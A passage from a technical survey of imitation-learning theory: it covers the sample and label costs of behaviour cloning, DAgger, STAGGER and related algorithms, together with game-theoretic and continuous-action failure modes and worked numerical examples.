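When p = 0, the expert is always in control and the bound is the same as for behaviour cloning. With p = 0.01 and q = 1%, the running example needs 5,000 episodes, the same as with μ = 1, but with no limit on how much reward the worst mistake can lose. The weakness is that q depends on how training goes, so it is not known in advance. The rule also requires an estimate of how much reward each action would lose, which is more information than a label provides.

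### Opponents who leave the demonstrated path

In a game, another player can take a learner to an unfamiliar state even if the learner makes no mistake. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The two experts play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing only its own policy. The learner copies both experts, and its error is the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching from its learned policy to the best reply against the other's learned policy. A small gap means that no opponent can exploit the learned policies by much.

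The follow-up by Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, contains a game with only three states. In the first state, player 2 chooses whether to move to a state with no rewards or to a contest like matching pennies, in which each player secretly picks a side of a coin and the winner depends on whether the sides match. The contest favours player 1 if both play it well, so an expert player 2 always chooses the state with no rewards.

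The demonstrations therefore never show how player 1 plays the contest. A copy of player 1 has to guess, and a new opponent can exploit the guess by entering the contest, a move that would lose against the real expert. For any offline algorithm, some version of the contest leaves a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60, however many demonstrations there are. With H = 50 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is about 0.8, which is modest but grows linearly with the horizon.

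The first paper gives a harsher example, in which the gap is on the order of the full horizon even with unlimited data and known dynamics. A learner that knows the dynamics can predict where each combination of actions leads, but not how the experts would play once there. The paper's positive result for behaviour cloning suggested that cloning should work when the best replies to the experts stay within the demonstrated states. The three-state game meets that condition, but cloning still fails because the dangerous opponent replies to the cloned policy, not to the expert.

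The follow-up measures the problem with a coefficient, C_max. An opponent who plays the best reply to any given policy may, against an expert, reach some states more often than the demonstrations do. C_max is the largest factor by which this can happen, and it is infinite if such an opponent can reach a state that the demonstrations never contain. Every offline algorithm needs at least order C_max/ε² samples in the worst case, because the learner may have to tell apart two similar contests that only one demonstration in C_max reaches. Behaviour cloning needs order H⁴|S|A·C_max²/ε², where A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions.

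The number of trajectories also grows as 1/ε² here, compared with 1/ε in the single-agent bounds. Small errors in a cloned policy's action frequencies average out when the environment doesn't react to them. But an opponent who knows the policy can always exploit whichever action it plays slightly too often, so the frequencies must be accurate, and estimating a frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations.

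Querying the expert removes the dependence on C_max, because the learner can send player 2 into the contest during training and ask what player 1 should do. Unlike labels in the inescapable bad state, these answers are useful. Freihaut and colleagues first give an algorithm, MAIL-BRO, that repeatedly finds the best reply to its current policies, plays against it and asks the expert about the states that come up. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries, but it also requires an oracle that supplies the best replies.

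Their second algorithm, MURMAIL, does not need the oracle. It trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, and estimates the difference by sampling two expert actions at each state. This raises the number of queries to order 1/ε⁸. In experiments on their own hard game, cloning failed when the demonstrations missed states that a best response could reach, while MURMAIL kept reducing the Nash gap. When the demonstrations covered those states, cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL.

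The follow-up algorithm, MAIL-WARM, reduces the number of queries to order 1/ε², and no interactive algorithm can scale better as ε shrinks. Before imitation starts, it learns how to reach each state at each step while the other player follows the expert, so that its later queries cover every state the other player could bring about. The full bound is H⁷|S|³A³/ε², or about 5 × 10¹⁹ queries with the running example's numbers. By the same formulas, behaviour cloning needs fewer expert actions until C_max reaches the tens of thousands.

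## Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss

The H² in the offline lower bound comes from experts that use a separate policy at every step. For an expert that uses one policy throughout, the classical analysis of behaviour cloning is too loose by a factor of H. Foster and colleagues proved this for any finite, realizable policy class when the learner does not know the transition probabilities, measuring sample size in whole expert trajectories.

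The learner chooses the policy π in the class Π with the smallest logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an expert action a. This policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability. The same loss is standard for training language models to predict the next token.

Let R be the most total reward that an episode can pay, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

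J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The classical argument gives a bound of order RH·log|Π|/N, which is H times larger. In the running example R = H = 50, and a stationary deterministic policy is one of 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables, so log|Π| = 100·ln 4, or about 139. The new bound then asks for about 6,900 trajectories to reach a suboptimality of 1, and the classical one for about 350,000. (With the factor of 8 and δ = 5%, the 6,900 becomes 57,000.)

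The horizon now matters only through R. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 however long the episode is. A clone that may fail up to 2% more often than the expert therefore needs the same 6,900 trajectories whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000, provided that the longer task doesn't need a larger policy class.

### Where the factor of H goes

The classical argument bounds the per-step error rate by log|Π|/N and multiplies it by RH. The bound and the multiplication are each tight for some problems, but not for the same ones. When the per-step error rate is as high as log|Π|/N, the mistakes come in long runs, so relatively few episodes contain any. When each bad episode contains a single mistake, as on the cliff, the factor of H is necessary, but the per-step error rate is already H times smaller.

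Foster and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a whole trajectory as one sample:

1. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the start probability, the transition probabilities and the probabilities that π gives to the actions. Only the last group depends on π. The policy with the smallest logarithmic loss is therefore also the one that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, even though the learner can't calculate the other factors.
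2. Let P and Q be the distributions over trajectories that the clone and the expert produce. Their squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P(o) − √Q(o))² over all trajectories o. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. By a standard theorem on maximum likelihood, it is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N. There is no H here, because N trajectories are N independent samples regardless of their length.
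3. Let D(π, π′) be the probability that, in an episode run by π, the policy π′ would choose a different action at one or more steps. If the expert is deterministic, D(π̂, π*) is at most 4 times the squared Hellinger distance.
4. D is symmetric, so D(π̂, π*) = D(π*, π̂).
5. The clone loses at most R in any episode where it departs from the expert, so its suboptimality is at most R·D(π*, π̂).

The symmetry removes the factor of H. As long as two policies agree, they produce the same episode, so the probability that they agree from start to finish doesn't depend on which of them chooses the actions. D is 1 minus this probability. A per-step error rate is not symmetric, because it also counts mistakes after the first disagreement, which don't affect D.

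Squaring the Hellinger distance also matters. Bounding the lost reward by the total variation distance would be trivial but would give a rate of only 1/√N.

The logarithmic loss matters less for a deterministic expert than the method's name suggests. Suppose that Π contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's. A learner that minimises the number of disagreements with the expert will find a policy that makes no mistakes on the recorded trajectories, and Foster and colleagues show that it gets the same rate as one that minimises the logarithmic loss. Most of the improvement in this case comes from a better analysis of an old algorithm.

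The logarithmic loss is easier to optimise and also works for stochastic experts. Foster and colleagues add that it tolerates imperfect optimisation better, because a leftover training error of e adds order R·e to the suboptimality, compared with RH·e when the learner counts disagreements. Part of that difference arises because they average the disagreements over the H steps but sum the logarithmic loss.

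### One policy or fifty

If the expert may use a different table at each step, there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible policies in the running example. Then log|Π| is 50 times larger, and the bound rises from 6,900 to about 350,000 trajectories. This agrees with the tabular H² bound except for a factor of ln 4. The result depends on parameter sharing, which means using one policy, or one set of parameters, at all time steps. Rajaraman and colleagues had found linear growth in H for linear policies. Foster and colleagues extended this to arbitrary finite classes and showed that ordinary cloning achieves it.

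They also analysed a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss. At every step h, it weights each candidate rule by the probability that the rule gave to all the expert's earlier labels at that step, and acts according to the weighted mixture. If Π_h is the set of rules that the class allows at step h, the suboptimality is of order

μ·(log|Π₁| + … + log|Π_H|)/N.

N is the number of interactive episodes, each with a label at every state. The table gives the resulting guarantees for the running example when μ = 1.

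| Method | Same policy at all steps | Separate policy at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with the logarithmic loss | 6,900 trajectories | 350,000 trajectories |
| DAgger with the logarithmic loss | 6,900 episodes | 6,900 episodes |

When the steps have separate policies, DAgger gains a factor of R/μ, the same fiftyfold gap as between the tabular guarantees. With a shared policy, it gains nothing unless μ is well below 1. Its guarantee stays at 6,900 because this version of DAgger learns each step separately and so does not use the sharing. Foster and colleagues point out that practically all applied imitation learning shares parameters across steps, which makes the left-hand column more relevant.

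### A lower bound for interactive learners too

These are guarantees, so a better interactive algorithm might still improve on 6,900. Foster and colleagues use a two-state process to show that no algorithm can improve on linear growth in H for every class. Each episode starts in the rare state with a small probability Δ and otherwise in the common state, and it stays in its starting state throughout. The two candidate experts take the same action in the common state but different actions in the rare one. The learner receives reward only in the rare state, where it gets 1 point for each step on which it takes the expert's action.

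If Δ is 1/N, there is a 37% chance that none of N episodes starts in the rare state. The learner then has to guess between the candidates, and a wrong guess loses all H points whenever a later episode starts in that state. The expected loss is therefore of order H/N. Interaction doesn't help, because the learner can't steer towards the rare state. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help either, because the only unknown is what the expert does. The expected loss is this large even though one wrong action loses only 1 point, so that μ = 1.

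With two candidates and H = 50, this gives about 9 episodes for an expected loss of 1. But the same calculation with 99 rare states, and a random choice among four actions in each, gives about 1,400, so in the worst case every learner in the running example needs at least that many episodes, with or without interaction.

A variant covers learners that decide when to ask the expert for an action. It has m equally likely starting states, and the expert takes action *a* in all of them, or in all but one unknown state, where it takes action *b*. Foster and colleagues count the episodes in which the learner asks at least once. A learner that asks in fewer than about m episodes has an expected loss of order H/m. The narrow band in ordinary active learning poses the same difficulty. Cloning needs only a logarithmic factor more episodes than this.

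### Experts that choose at random

A stochastic expert breaks the proof at step 3. If the expert flips a coin, two runs of its own policy will disagree, so D isn't zero even for a perfect copy. Foster and colleagues use a different argument for this case and obtain a suboptimality of order

√(σ²·log|Π|/N) + R·log N·log|Π|/N.

The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. At each step, the expected reward after the expert's chosen action may differ from its average over all the actions the expert might have chosen in that state. To get σ², this difference is squared, averaged over episodes and summed over steps. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than R².

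When σ² is large, the first term dominates and the error shrinks only as 1/√N. In the running example σ² can be as large as 2,500, and for a class with log|Π| = 139 the first term alone then requires about 350,000 trajectories. If no single action can change the expected reward by more than 1 point in either direction, σ² is at most 50 and the first term requires about 6,900 trajectories.

The slower rate is unavoidable in general. Suppose the first action of an episode determines whether the remaining steps all give full reward or all give none, and the expert takes one of two actions slightly more than half the time. N episodes are too few to distinguish a preference of order 1/√N from the opposite one. The learner also has no information about which action leads to reward, so getting the preference wrong may reduce its expected return by order H/√N. Foster and colleagues prove a lower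 bound of order √(σ²/N) for all learners, including interactive ones, in a process with three states and two candidate policies.

The 1/√N lower bound is consistent with the rate of about 1/N that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for stochastic experts in small tables, because their bound is on the average over data sets. A clone that copies observed frequencies sometimes does better than the expert and sometimes worse, and these deviations largely cancel in the average. The 1/√N lower bound means that, with probability at least 1/8, the learner does worse than the expert by that amount.

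### A state that reveals the expert

Neither cloning nor DAgger is designed to seek out informative states. Foster and colleagues built an example where this is a serious handicap. They add a third action to the two-state process, which leads from the common state to a new "revealing" state. The two candidate experts take different actions there, so a single label from that state identifies the expert. No reward is at stake in this state, and neither expert ever visits it.

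A learner that tries the new action can find out which candidate policy is the expert's in the first episode that starts in the common state, as almost every episode does. It then has zero suboptimality whatever the rewards are, even if μ = H. An offline learner still has suboptimality of order H/N because the demonstrations never include the revealing state. DAgger does no better if it runs mixtures of the candidate policies, because neither candidate takes the new action and DAgger therefore never gets a label in the revealing state.

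The exploring learner, however, knows both candidates, knows that they differ in the revealing state and knows how to get there. By contrast, in the lower-bound environment of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert's choices in different states are independent, so a label in an out-of-the-way state gives no information about the others. Foster and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived but suggest that deliberately gathering information could be a useful principle for interactive algorithms. They also give examples where interaction helps because part of the expert's policy is hard to represent.

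### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues trained clones on four tasks and varied the episode length to test whether cloning gets worse as the horizon grows. They scaled the rewards to keep R constant and gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert so that realizability held.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine actions, which the player sees as images. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in both. With the number of trajectories fixed, a longer horizon hardly changed the clone's suboptimality in Walker2d and slightly reduced it in BeamRider. They suspect that longer episodes help in BeamRider because each trajectory contains more examples of the same policy. These results are consistent with the upper bound, which covers the worst case.

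In the other two tasks, the clones did worse at longer horizons. The effect was slight in Car, where a vehicle has to change lanes to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. In Dyck, where a small transformer has to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, suboptimality clearly increased with H. Foster and colleagues attribute this increase to log|Π|, because an expert needs a more complex network for longer bracket sequences. They used the size of the expert's weights as a rough, indirect measure of complexity. It grew quickly with H in Dyck and slowly in Car, which fits the theory.

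These experiments support the claim that cloning can handle long episodes, but none of them included an interactive learner, so they can't show whether DAgger would have needed fewer episodes.

Squared error, the usual loss for continuous actions, worked about as well overall as the logarithmic loss in Walker2d. But during a training run with squared error, policies with nearly the same validation error could earn quite different rewards.

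### When actions are continuous

A robot arm's actions are forces or positions, which a learner can approximate but will hardly ever reproduce exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that this undermines the earlier guarantees. They consider a learner that uses n exact samples to estimate a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but its probability of predicting a new value exactly remains zero.

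For such a learner D equals 1, because the clone differs from the expert at some step of virtually every episode. The bound R·D then equals R, which is the most the clone could lose anyway. The theorem by Foster and colleagues holds for continuous actions if Π is finite and contains the expert. But the class of all smooth policies is infinite, and a finite grid of policies would generally contain only a policy close to the expert, not the expert itself. The differing assumption is therefore whether the learner can match the expert's actions exactly with high probability or only come close to them.

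Small errors can then grow exponentially. In a simplified example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the state is a single number x that should stay near zero. At each step the environment multiplies x by a fixed number, either 1.1 or −1.1 (values chosen for illustration), and adds the learner's action. If the multiplier is 1.1, the action −1.1x brings the state to zero at once. If it is −1.1, the same action turns x into −2.2x. Whatever multiple of x the learner chooses as its action, x grows in magnitude by at least 10% a step in one of the two cases. Expert demonstrations that stay exactly at zero can't show which case applies.

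This environment is unstable without control, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that the problem can arise even in very stable ones. They construct pairs of two-dimensional systems in which any disturbance dies out exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. The demonstrations look the same in both systems of a pair, but each expert would destabilise the other system. Applying no control would keep either system stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A learner that copies the demonstrated actions smoothly amplifies its own small errors in at least one of the systems.

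Their theorem compares the clone's error on the expert's states with its error when it runs. For any learner that has only demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy, whatever the training method, the error when the clone runs can be larger by a factor of order 1.05^H, up to a fixed cap. A policy is simple if it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds no randomness that depends on the state. The factor is about 11 for H = 50 and about 17,000 for H = 200. If the training error falls as 1/N, the learner needs more trajectories by the same factor to compensate.

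If the environment may be unstable when left alone, the factor rises to 2^H, and no offline learner can avoid this, however complicated its policy. The proof requires a large enough state dimension, about 37 for H = 50. Both results also depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics, since otherwise it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

These are worst cases, and Walker2d, which has continuous actions, showed no such growth up to 500 steps. But Simchowitz and colleagues found that a standard clone on their own hard system performed worse and worse during training while its validation error fell. Random actions did better than any trained policy because the system is stable without control.

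The lower bounds apply only to offline learners, so interaction could still save an exponential amount of data, but less demanding remedies may exist. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two that robotics researchers already use. Neither requires the expert to be available to answer the learner's queries.

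In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without checking its state between them. This helps if the environment is stable on its own, because disturbances then fade during a chunk, whereas a slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the policy's error when it runs is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on H. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability. They measure error as the squared distance between the clone's trajectory and the expert's, capped at each step.

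One approach for unstable environments adds noise to the controls during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off course, and the learner records the action the expert intended in response, without the noise. The theorem assumes that half of the trajectories are noisy and half are ordinary, because noisy ones alone can leave an error that more data doesn't remove. The learned policy's error when it is run is then at most of order H/s² times its error on the combined data, where s is the size of the noise. The error therefore grows linearly in H instead of exponentially, provided that the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances.

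Noise works even when the clone's mistakes are unknown, because noise and mistakes both enter the system through the actions. Noise moves the state furthest in the directions in which a small error grows fastest, so the data contain the most corrections in the directions where the need for them is greatest.

In the experiments, executing longer chunks greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task, where a low-level controller keeps the arm stable. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller. Training on noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger there, and could work better in the harder Humanoid task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the poor states that DAgger's early policies reach.

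A noisy demonstration contains the same H expert actions as an ordinary one, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unsuitable for delicate work. They leave open how much repeated interaction would add once the demonstrations contain noise.

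## Paying for each labelled state

Foster and colleagues found that interaction brings no general improvement for a shared policy, but they counted episodes. In their bounds, a fully labelled episode is one unit, however many actions the expert had to supply. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels instead and prove that interaction has an advantage if mistakes are easy to undo.

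Their expert is deterministic and follows the same policy at every step of an episode. The learner has a class of B policies that contains the expert's, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. It can run as many episodes as it likes, because the analysis counts only the expert's labels.

### Labels in blocks of H

In the running example, cloning with the logarithmic loss needs 6,900 trajectories, which contain 347,000 labels. DAgger's 6,900 episodes for μ = 1 contain the same number of labels.

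DAgger wastes many of its labels because it updates its policy only after a whole episode. If the policy makes a mistake at step 2 and stays stuck in one state until step 50, the expert labels that state dozens of times, although the first label would have been enough to correct the policy.

A better algorithm doesn't solve this if it still requests labels for whole episodes. In the two-state process behind the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, every episode stays in its starting state, so 50 labels from one episode contain no more information than one label. Li and Zhang also analyse TRAGGER, a new whole-episode version of DAgger. Even without recoverability, its suboptimality is of order R·log B/N, where R is the maximum total reward in an episode. This is the same rate as for cloning.

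### STAGGER

STAGGER, short for "state-wise DAgger", asks for one label per episode:

1. Give all B candidate policies equal weight.
2. Run an episode. At each step, draw a candidate according to the weights and take its action.
3. Pick one of the H visited states uniformly at random and ask the expert what to do there.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's action, then rescale the weights. If the candidates are deterministic, this removes every candidate that disagrees with the label and leaves the others equal.
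5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the learner has N_int labels. The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

Step 4 is the exponential weights method from online learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μH·(log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N_int.

The proof keeps track of the surviving candidates. Let p_n be the share of them that agree with the expert's answer in round n. That round removes the rest, so the fraction of the original B candidates that survive to the end is the product of all the p_n. The expert's policy always survives, so the product is at least 1/B. Taking logarithms gives

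log(1/p₁) + log(1/p₂) + … ≤ log B.

At the queried state, the learner's policy had probability 1 − p_n of choosing a wrong action, and 1 − p_n is never more than log(1/p_n). The probabilities of choosing a wrong action therefore add up to at most log B, however many rounds there are.

The learner queries one state drawn at random from each of its own episodes, so 1 − p_n is an unbiased estimate of the policy's error rate over the states it visits. Averaged over the rounds, the expected error rate is at most log B/N_int, so an episode contains at most H·log B/N_int mistakes on average. Each mistake loses at most μ, which gives the bound. The δ term comes from turning this average into a high-probability guarantee.

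In the running example with μ = 1, STAGGER needs about 6,900 labels, or 7,200 with the δ term at 5%. It also runs about 6,900 episodes, but the expert labels only one state in each.

The comparison with 347,000 is between two upper bounds, but a substantial part of the gap reflects a real difference in the number of labels needed. In the process with 99 rare starting states, an offline learner needs at least about 1,400 episodes, or about 70,000 labels. STAGGER's guarantee of about 7,000 labels applies to this process because μ = 1.

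In that process, an offline learner would do just as well if it could get a single labelled state from each demonstration. This isn't enough in general, because such labels control the error rate only on the expert's states, and the learner again needs 347,000 labels under the classical H² argument.

An interactive learner could manage with fewer than 6,900 labels. With a lookup table, STAGGER copies the labels it has and guesses elsewhere, so at most 100 of its labels can be new. A learner that chose which states to ask about, instead of drawing them at random, could avoid nearly all the repeats. General lower bounds for the number of single labels remain an open problem.

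### When interactive labels cost more

An expert may find it harder to label states from someone else's episode than to demonstrate. Li and Zhang therefore give each offline label a cost of 1 and each interactive label a cost of C, which is at least 1. To reach suboptimality ε, the two methods cost

- cloning: RH·log B/ε
- STAGGER: C·μH·log B/ε

Interaction is cheaper if C is less than R/μ. This is only a rule of thumb, because it compares upper bounds without their constants.

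With rewards of up to 1 per step, R = H, and the break-even cost in the running example is 50 when μ = 1 and 5 when μ = 10. On the cliff, μ is close to H, so interactive labels must cost about as little as offline ones to break even. The same is true of a task whose only reward is 1 for success at the end, if a single mistake can cause failure, because R and μ are then both 1.

Estimating C is difficult because people don't produce demonstrations one label at a time. Zhang, in *Understanding the utility of interaction in imitation learning*, lists more realistic cost models as an open problem, since demonstrating ten consecutive states should be much easier than labelling ten separate frames. When a driver's controls are recorded 20 times a second, each offline label takes 0.05 seconds. If judging a separate frame takes five seconds, C is 100 and cloning takes less of the driver's time in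 the running example, even with μ = 1.

### Starting from demonstrations

STAGGER has a cold-start problem. Its early policies may fail within a few steps, so most of the states they visit come after the failure. Li and Zhang address this with WARM-STAGGER, which combines N_off expert trajectories with interactive labels. It first removes every candidate that disagrees with a demonstrated action, then runs STAGGER on the rest.

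Its suboptimality is at most of the order of the smaller of

R·log B̃/N_off and μH·log B_bc/N_int.

B_bc is the number of candidates that fit the demonstrations, so the second term is never worse than for plain STAGGER. The first term can be worse than for cloning, because the learner draws a new candidate at every step and may combine the beginning of one policy with the end of another. B̃ is the number of all such combinations, and its logarithm can be up to H times log B. In the running example, the guarantee from demonstrations alone could require 347,000 trajectories instead of 6,900. Li and Zhang conjecture that log B is enough.

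This guarantee is a fallback, and a constructed environment shows how much the combination can gain. The expert drives along a cliff edge of N₀ states, where a wrong action sends the car over the cliff permanently. Occasionally the road leads onto a safe slope of N₁ states. There, the expert's action returns the car to the edge, and any wrong action leads to a rest area. The learner stays in the rest area until it takes the one action that leads out, which it rarely guesses because there are at least 10H actions.

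Each method used alone fails for its own reason:

- **Cloning** never sees the rest area, because the expert doesn't go there. To stay out of it, the clone has to learn the right action in most of the slope states, and N₁ is at least 160 times N₀.
- **STAGGER** falls off the edge almost as soon as it reaches an unlabelled state. The rest of the episode takes place at the bottom, so a randomly chosen state is a new edge state with probability at most 2/H.

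A few demonstrations cover the whole edge. WARM-STAGGER can then drive along it safely until it makes a mistake on the slope and gets stuck in the rest area. It spends most of the episode there, so the random draw is likely to pick that state for labelling, and one label teaches it how to leave. It then no longer has to learn the correct actions on the slope, because mistakes there have become harmless.

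For example, when H = 1,000, N₀ = 200 and N₁ = 32,000, cloning with fewer than 200 demonstrations (200,000 labels) has at least a 50% chance of losing half the expert's reward or more. The same is true of STAGGER with up to about 16,600 labels. WARM-STAGGER has at least a 50% chance of matching the expert after two demonstrations (2,000 labels) and three questions.

WARM-STAGGER's advantage over STAGGER depends on a long horizon. At H = 100 with the same N₀, the theorem gives about 1,700 labels for both, so it establishes no gain. But in a simulation with that horizon, 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER with 800 demonstrated labels learned much faster than either method alone at the same total number of labels. With only 200 demonstrated labels, it still had to learn much of the edge by falling off it.

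### Savings in experiments

Li and Zhang tested the methods on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo control tasks: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the learner's neural network had the same architecture as the expert's. The main comparison allowed 400 labels on Ant and Hopper and 1,200 on the other two.

According to Zhang, STAGGER matched cloning with at most half as many labels. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the theoretical maximum, which would be a factor of 1,000 if μ were 1. The setup also put cloning at a disadvantage because its labels came in order along the expert's episodes. Its 400 labels therefore covered less than half of one full episode, while STAGGER's came from 400 different episodes. The trends were similar with 2,000 and 4,000 labels, though these equal only two and four full demonstrations.

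The experiments used cost ratios of 1 and 2. WARM-STAGGER took an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels from demonstrations. When all labels cost the same, it performed about as well as STAGGER and somewhat better on Ant. When interactive labels cost twice as much, it did better than both alternatives with a suitable share of demonstrations, but the best share isn't known in advance. Zhang describes WARM-STAGGER as only "sometimes" more cost-efficient than both. Ratios of 1 and 2 are too low to test whether the break-even point lies near R/μ.

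TRAGGER, which labels whole episodes, gives more direct evidence that labelling in blocks wastes labels. It needed more labels than STAGGER and often did worse than cloning. The gap was largest on Ant and HalfCheetah, where a failed episode usually or always continues to the end. On Hopper and Walker2D, an episode stops when the robot fails, so TRAGGER wasted fewer labels on states after a failure.

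*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a larger saving at a higher budget. A policy cloned from 26,373 demonstrated labels succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, while one trained on the same number of labels from states the learner visited succeeded in 87.8%. Cloning reached only 78.8% with 111,555 labels, whereas the original demonstrations plus one round of DAgger reached 87.1% with a total of 57,125. The DAgger run would have cost as much as the larger cloning run if each interactive label cost about 2.8 times as much as an offline one.

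Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They compared cloning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and the expert model scores it. They made each expert by further training the student's own starting model, so realizability held. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning matched the expert, and distillation improved neither accuracy nor training speed. This fits the break-even rule. If only the final answer earns a reward, one wrong token in that answer can lose the whole reward, so R/μ is 1.

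Distillation can work with very few labels per episode. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained students on one randomly chosen token from each answer, and the students' reasoning improved in all nine pairings of teacher and student. Training on the one or two tokens where teacher and student differed most usually matched or beat training on every token. But finding those tokens requires the teacher's score for the whole answer, so only choosing tokens at random could reduce the number of teacher queries.

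### What the guarantee assumes

STAGGER's proof requires the expert's policy to remain a candidate in every round. If a deterministic expert mislabels one state, step 4 permanently removes the correct policy. The same happens when the expert chooses at random between two good actions and all the candidates are deterministic. Without realizability, step 4 may eventually remove every candidate.

The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, but the MuJoCo robots have continuous ones. Keeping a weight for each policy is impractical for most large classes, so in the experiments Li and Zhang retrained a neural network after each label instead.

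The assumption that a learner can run as many episodes as it needs is a strong one outside a simulator. STAGGER runs an unfinished policy for a whole episode to obtain one label, so the running example would require 6,900 trial runs on a physical robot, and many of the early ones could end in a crash.

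## Asking the expert only when the learner is uncertain

STAGGER draws each question at random from the states of an episode, so a learner that already knows most of the task asks mostly about states it handles correctly. The learner could instead ask only when it is unsure what the expert would do. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for this, with guarantees on both the suboptimality and the number of labels. The algorithm does not require recoverability or known dynamics.

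Their expert is noisy and draws its answer in each state from a fixed distribution over the actions. The learner tries to match the expert's preferred policy, which always takes the most likely action and may earn more reward than the expert.

### When to ask

The algorithm, RAVIOLI, has a class of models for each step of the episode. A model assigns probabilities to the expert's possible answers in every state. At each step, the learner does the following:

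1. It takes the action that its current model ranks highest.
2. It finds all the models in the class that stay close to its own past predictions on the states it has asked about.
3. It checks how much these models differ from its own in the current state. If the difference could change the top-ranked action, it asks the expert and updates its model with the answer.

RAIL picked its questions from a pool of simulated states, but RAVIOLI has to decide about each state as it arrives.

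With high probability, the models in step 2 always include the true one. When the learner doesn't ask, all of these models rank the same action highest, so the learner takes the expert's preferred action. The learner therefore makes mistakes only in states where it asks.

The number of mistakes depends on the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely actions. A driver who brakes at a certain point 80% of the time and otherwise keeps going has a margin of 0.6 there. Suppose there are two actions and the margin is above a threshold τ. If the learner picks the wrong action, its estimate of the gap must be off by more than τ. The squared errors on the states it has asked about add up to at most some number L, so it can make this mistake at most L/τ² times at each step of the episode. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, L is about log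 B for a class of B models and about d for linear models with d features.

The learner also asks in states where it is right but can't yet be sure. The eluder dimension E limits how often this happens. E is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some model is clearly wrong there but nearly matches the truth on all the earlier states. For a lookup table with 100 states, E is about 100, because an answer in one state gives no information about the others. If the expert's preference is a weighted sum of speed and distance, accurate answers in two suitable states determine both weights, so E is about 2.

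Let n be the number of times, over all N episodes, that the preferred policy would have met a state with a margin of at most τ. The total reward lost over the N episodes is then of order

H·n + H²L/τ²,

and the number of labels is of order

H·n + H²LE/τ².

Both bounds hold for whichever τ makes them smallest. Dividing the first by N gives the average suboptimality.

Low margins matter only along the path that the preferred policy would have taken. The learner stays on that path until its first mistake in an episode, and the analysis already allows for losing all H points after that. The expert can therefore be unsure about states that only a bad learner reaches. Sekhari and colleagues think this is realistic for human drivers, who may be confident in familiar traffic but not in a rare emergency.

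### What the bounds give

In the running example with a separate lookup table for each step, L and E are both about 100. If the expert always gives its preferred action, the margin is 1, and the formulas give 250,000 episodes and 25 million labels for a suboptimality of 1. Those episodes contain only 12.5 million steps, so the label bound allows two questions per step, even though the tables have only 5,000 entries in total. The bound becomes useful at stricter targets, which require more episodes but leave it unchanged. At a target suboptimality of 0.01, it limits the learner to asking at about 2% of its steps.

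With a noisy expert, both bounds grow as 1/τ². At a margin of τ = 0.2, they are 25 times larger than for a noiseless expert, because it takes many answers to tell a 60–40 preference from a 40–60 one.

Noise in the expert's choices can hurt a purely offline learner far more than an interactive one. Sekhari and colleagues use a binary tree with H levels and one especially rewarding leaf, where the expert picks the preferred branch 75% of the time at each level. With H = 50, only about one demonstration in 1.8 million follows the preferred path to that leaf. They state a lower bound of order 2^H demonstrations, but their proof supports only (4/3)^H, which is still exponential. An interactive learner can identify the preferred first branch with a few dozen labels, take it in every later episode and then work on the next one.

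The narrow-band problem from ordinary active learning makes some dependence on a quantity like E unavoidable. If the expert may make an exception in one of 100 states, a learner that asks fewer than about 100 questions over 10,000 independent decisions makes on the order of 100 mistakes in the worst case.

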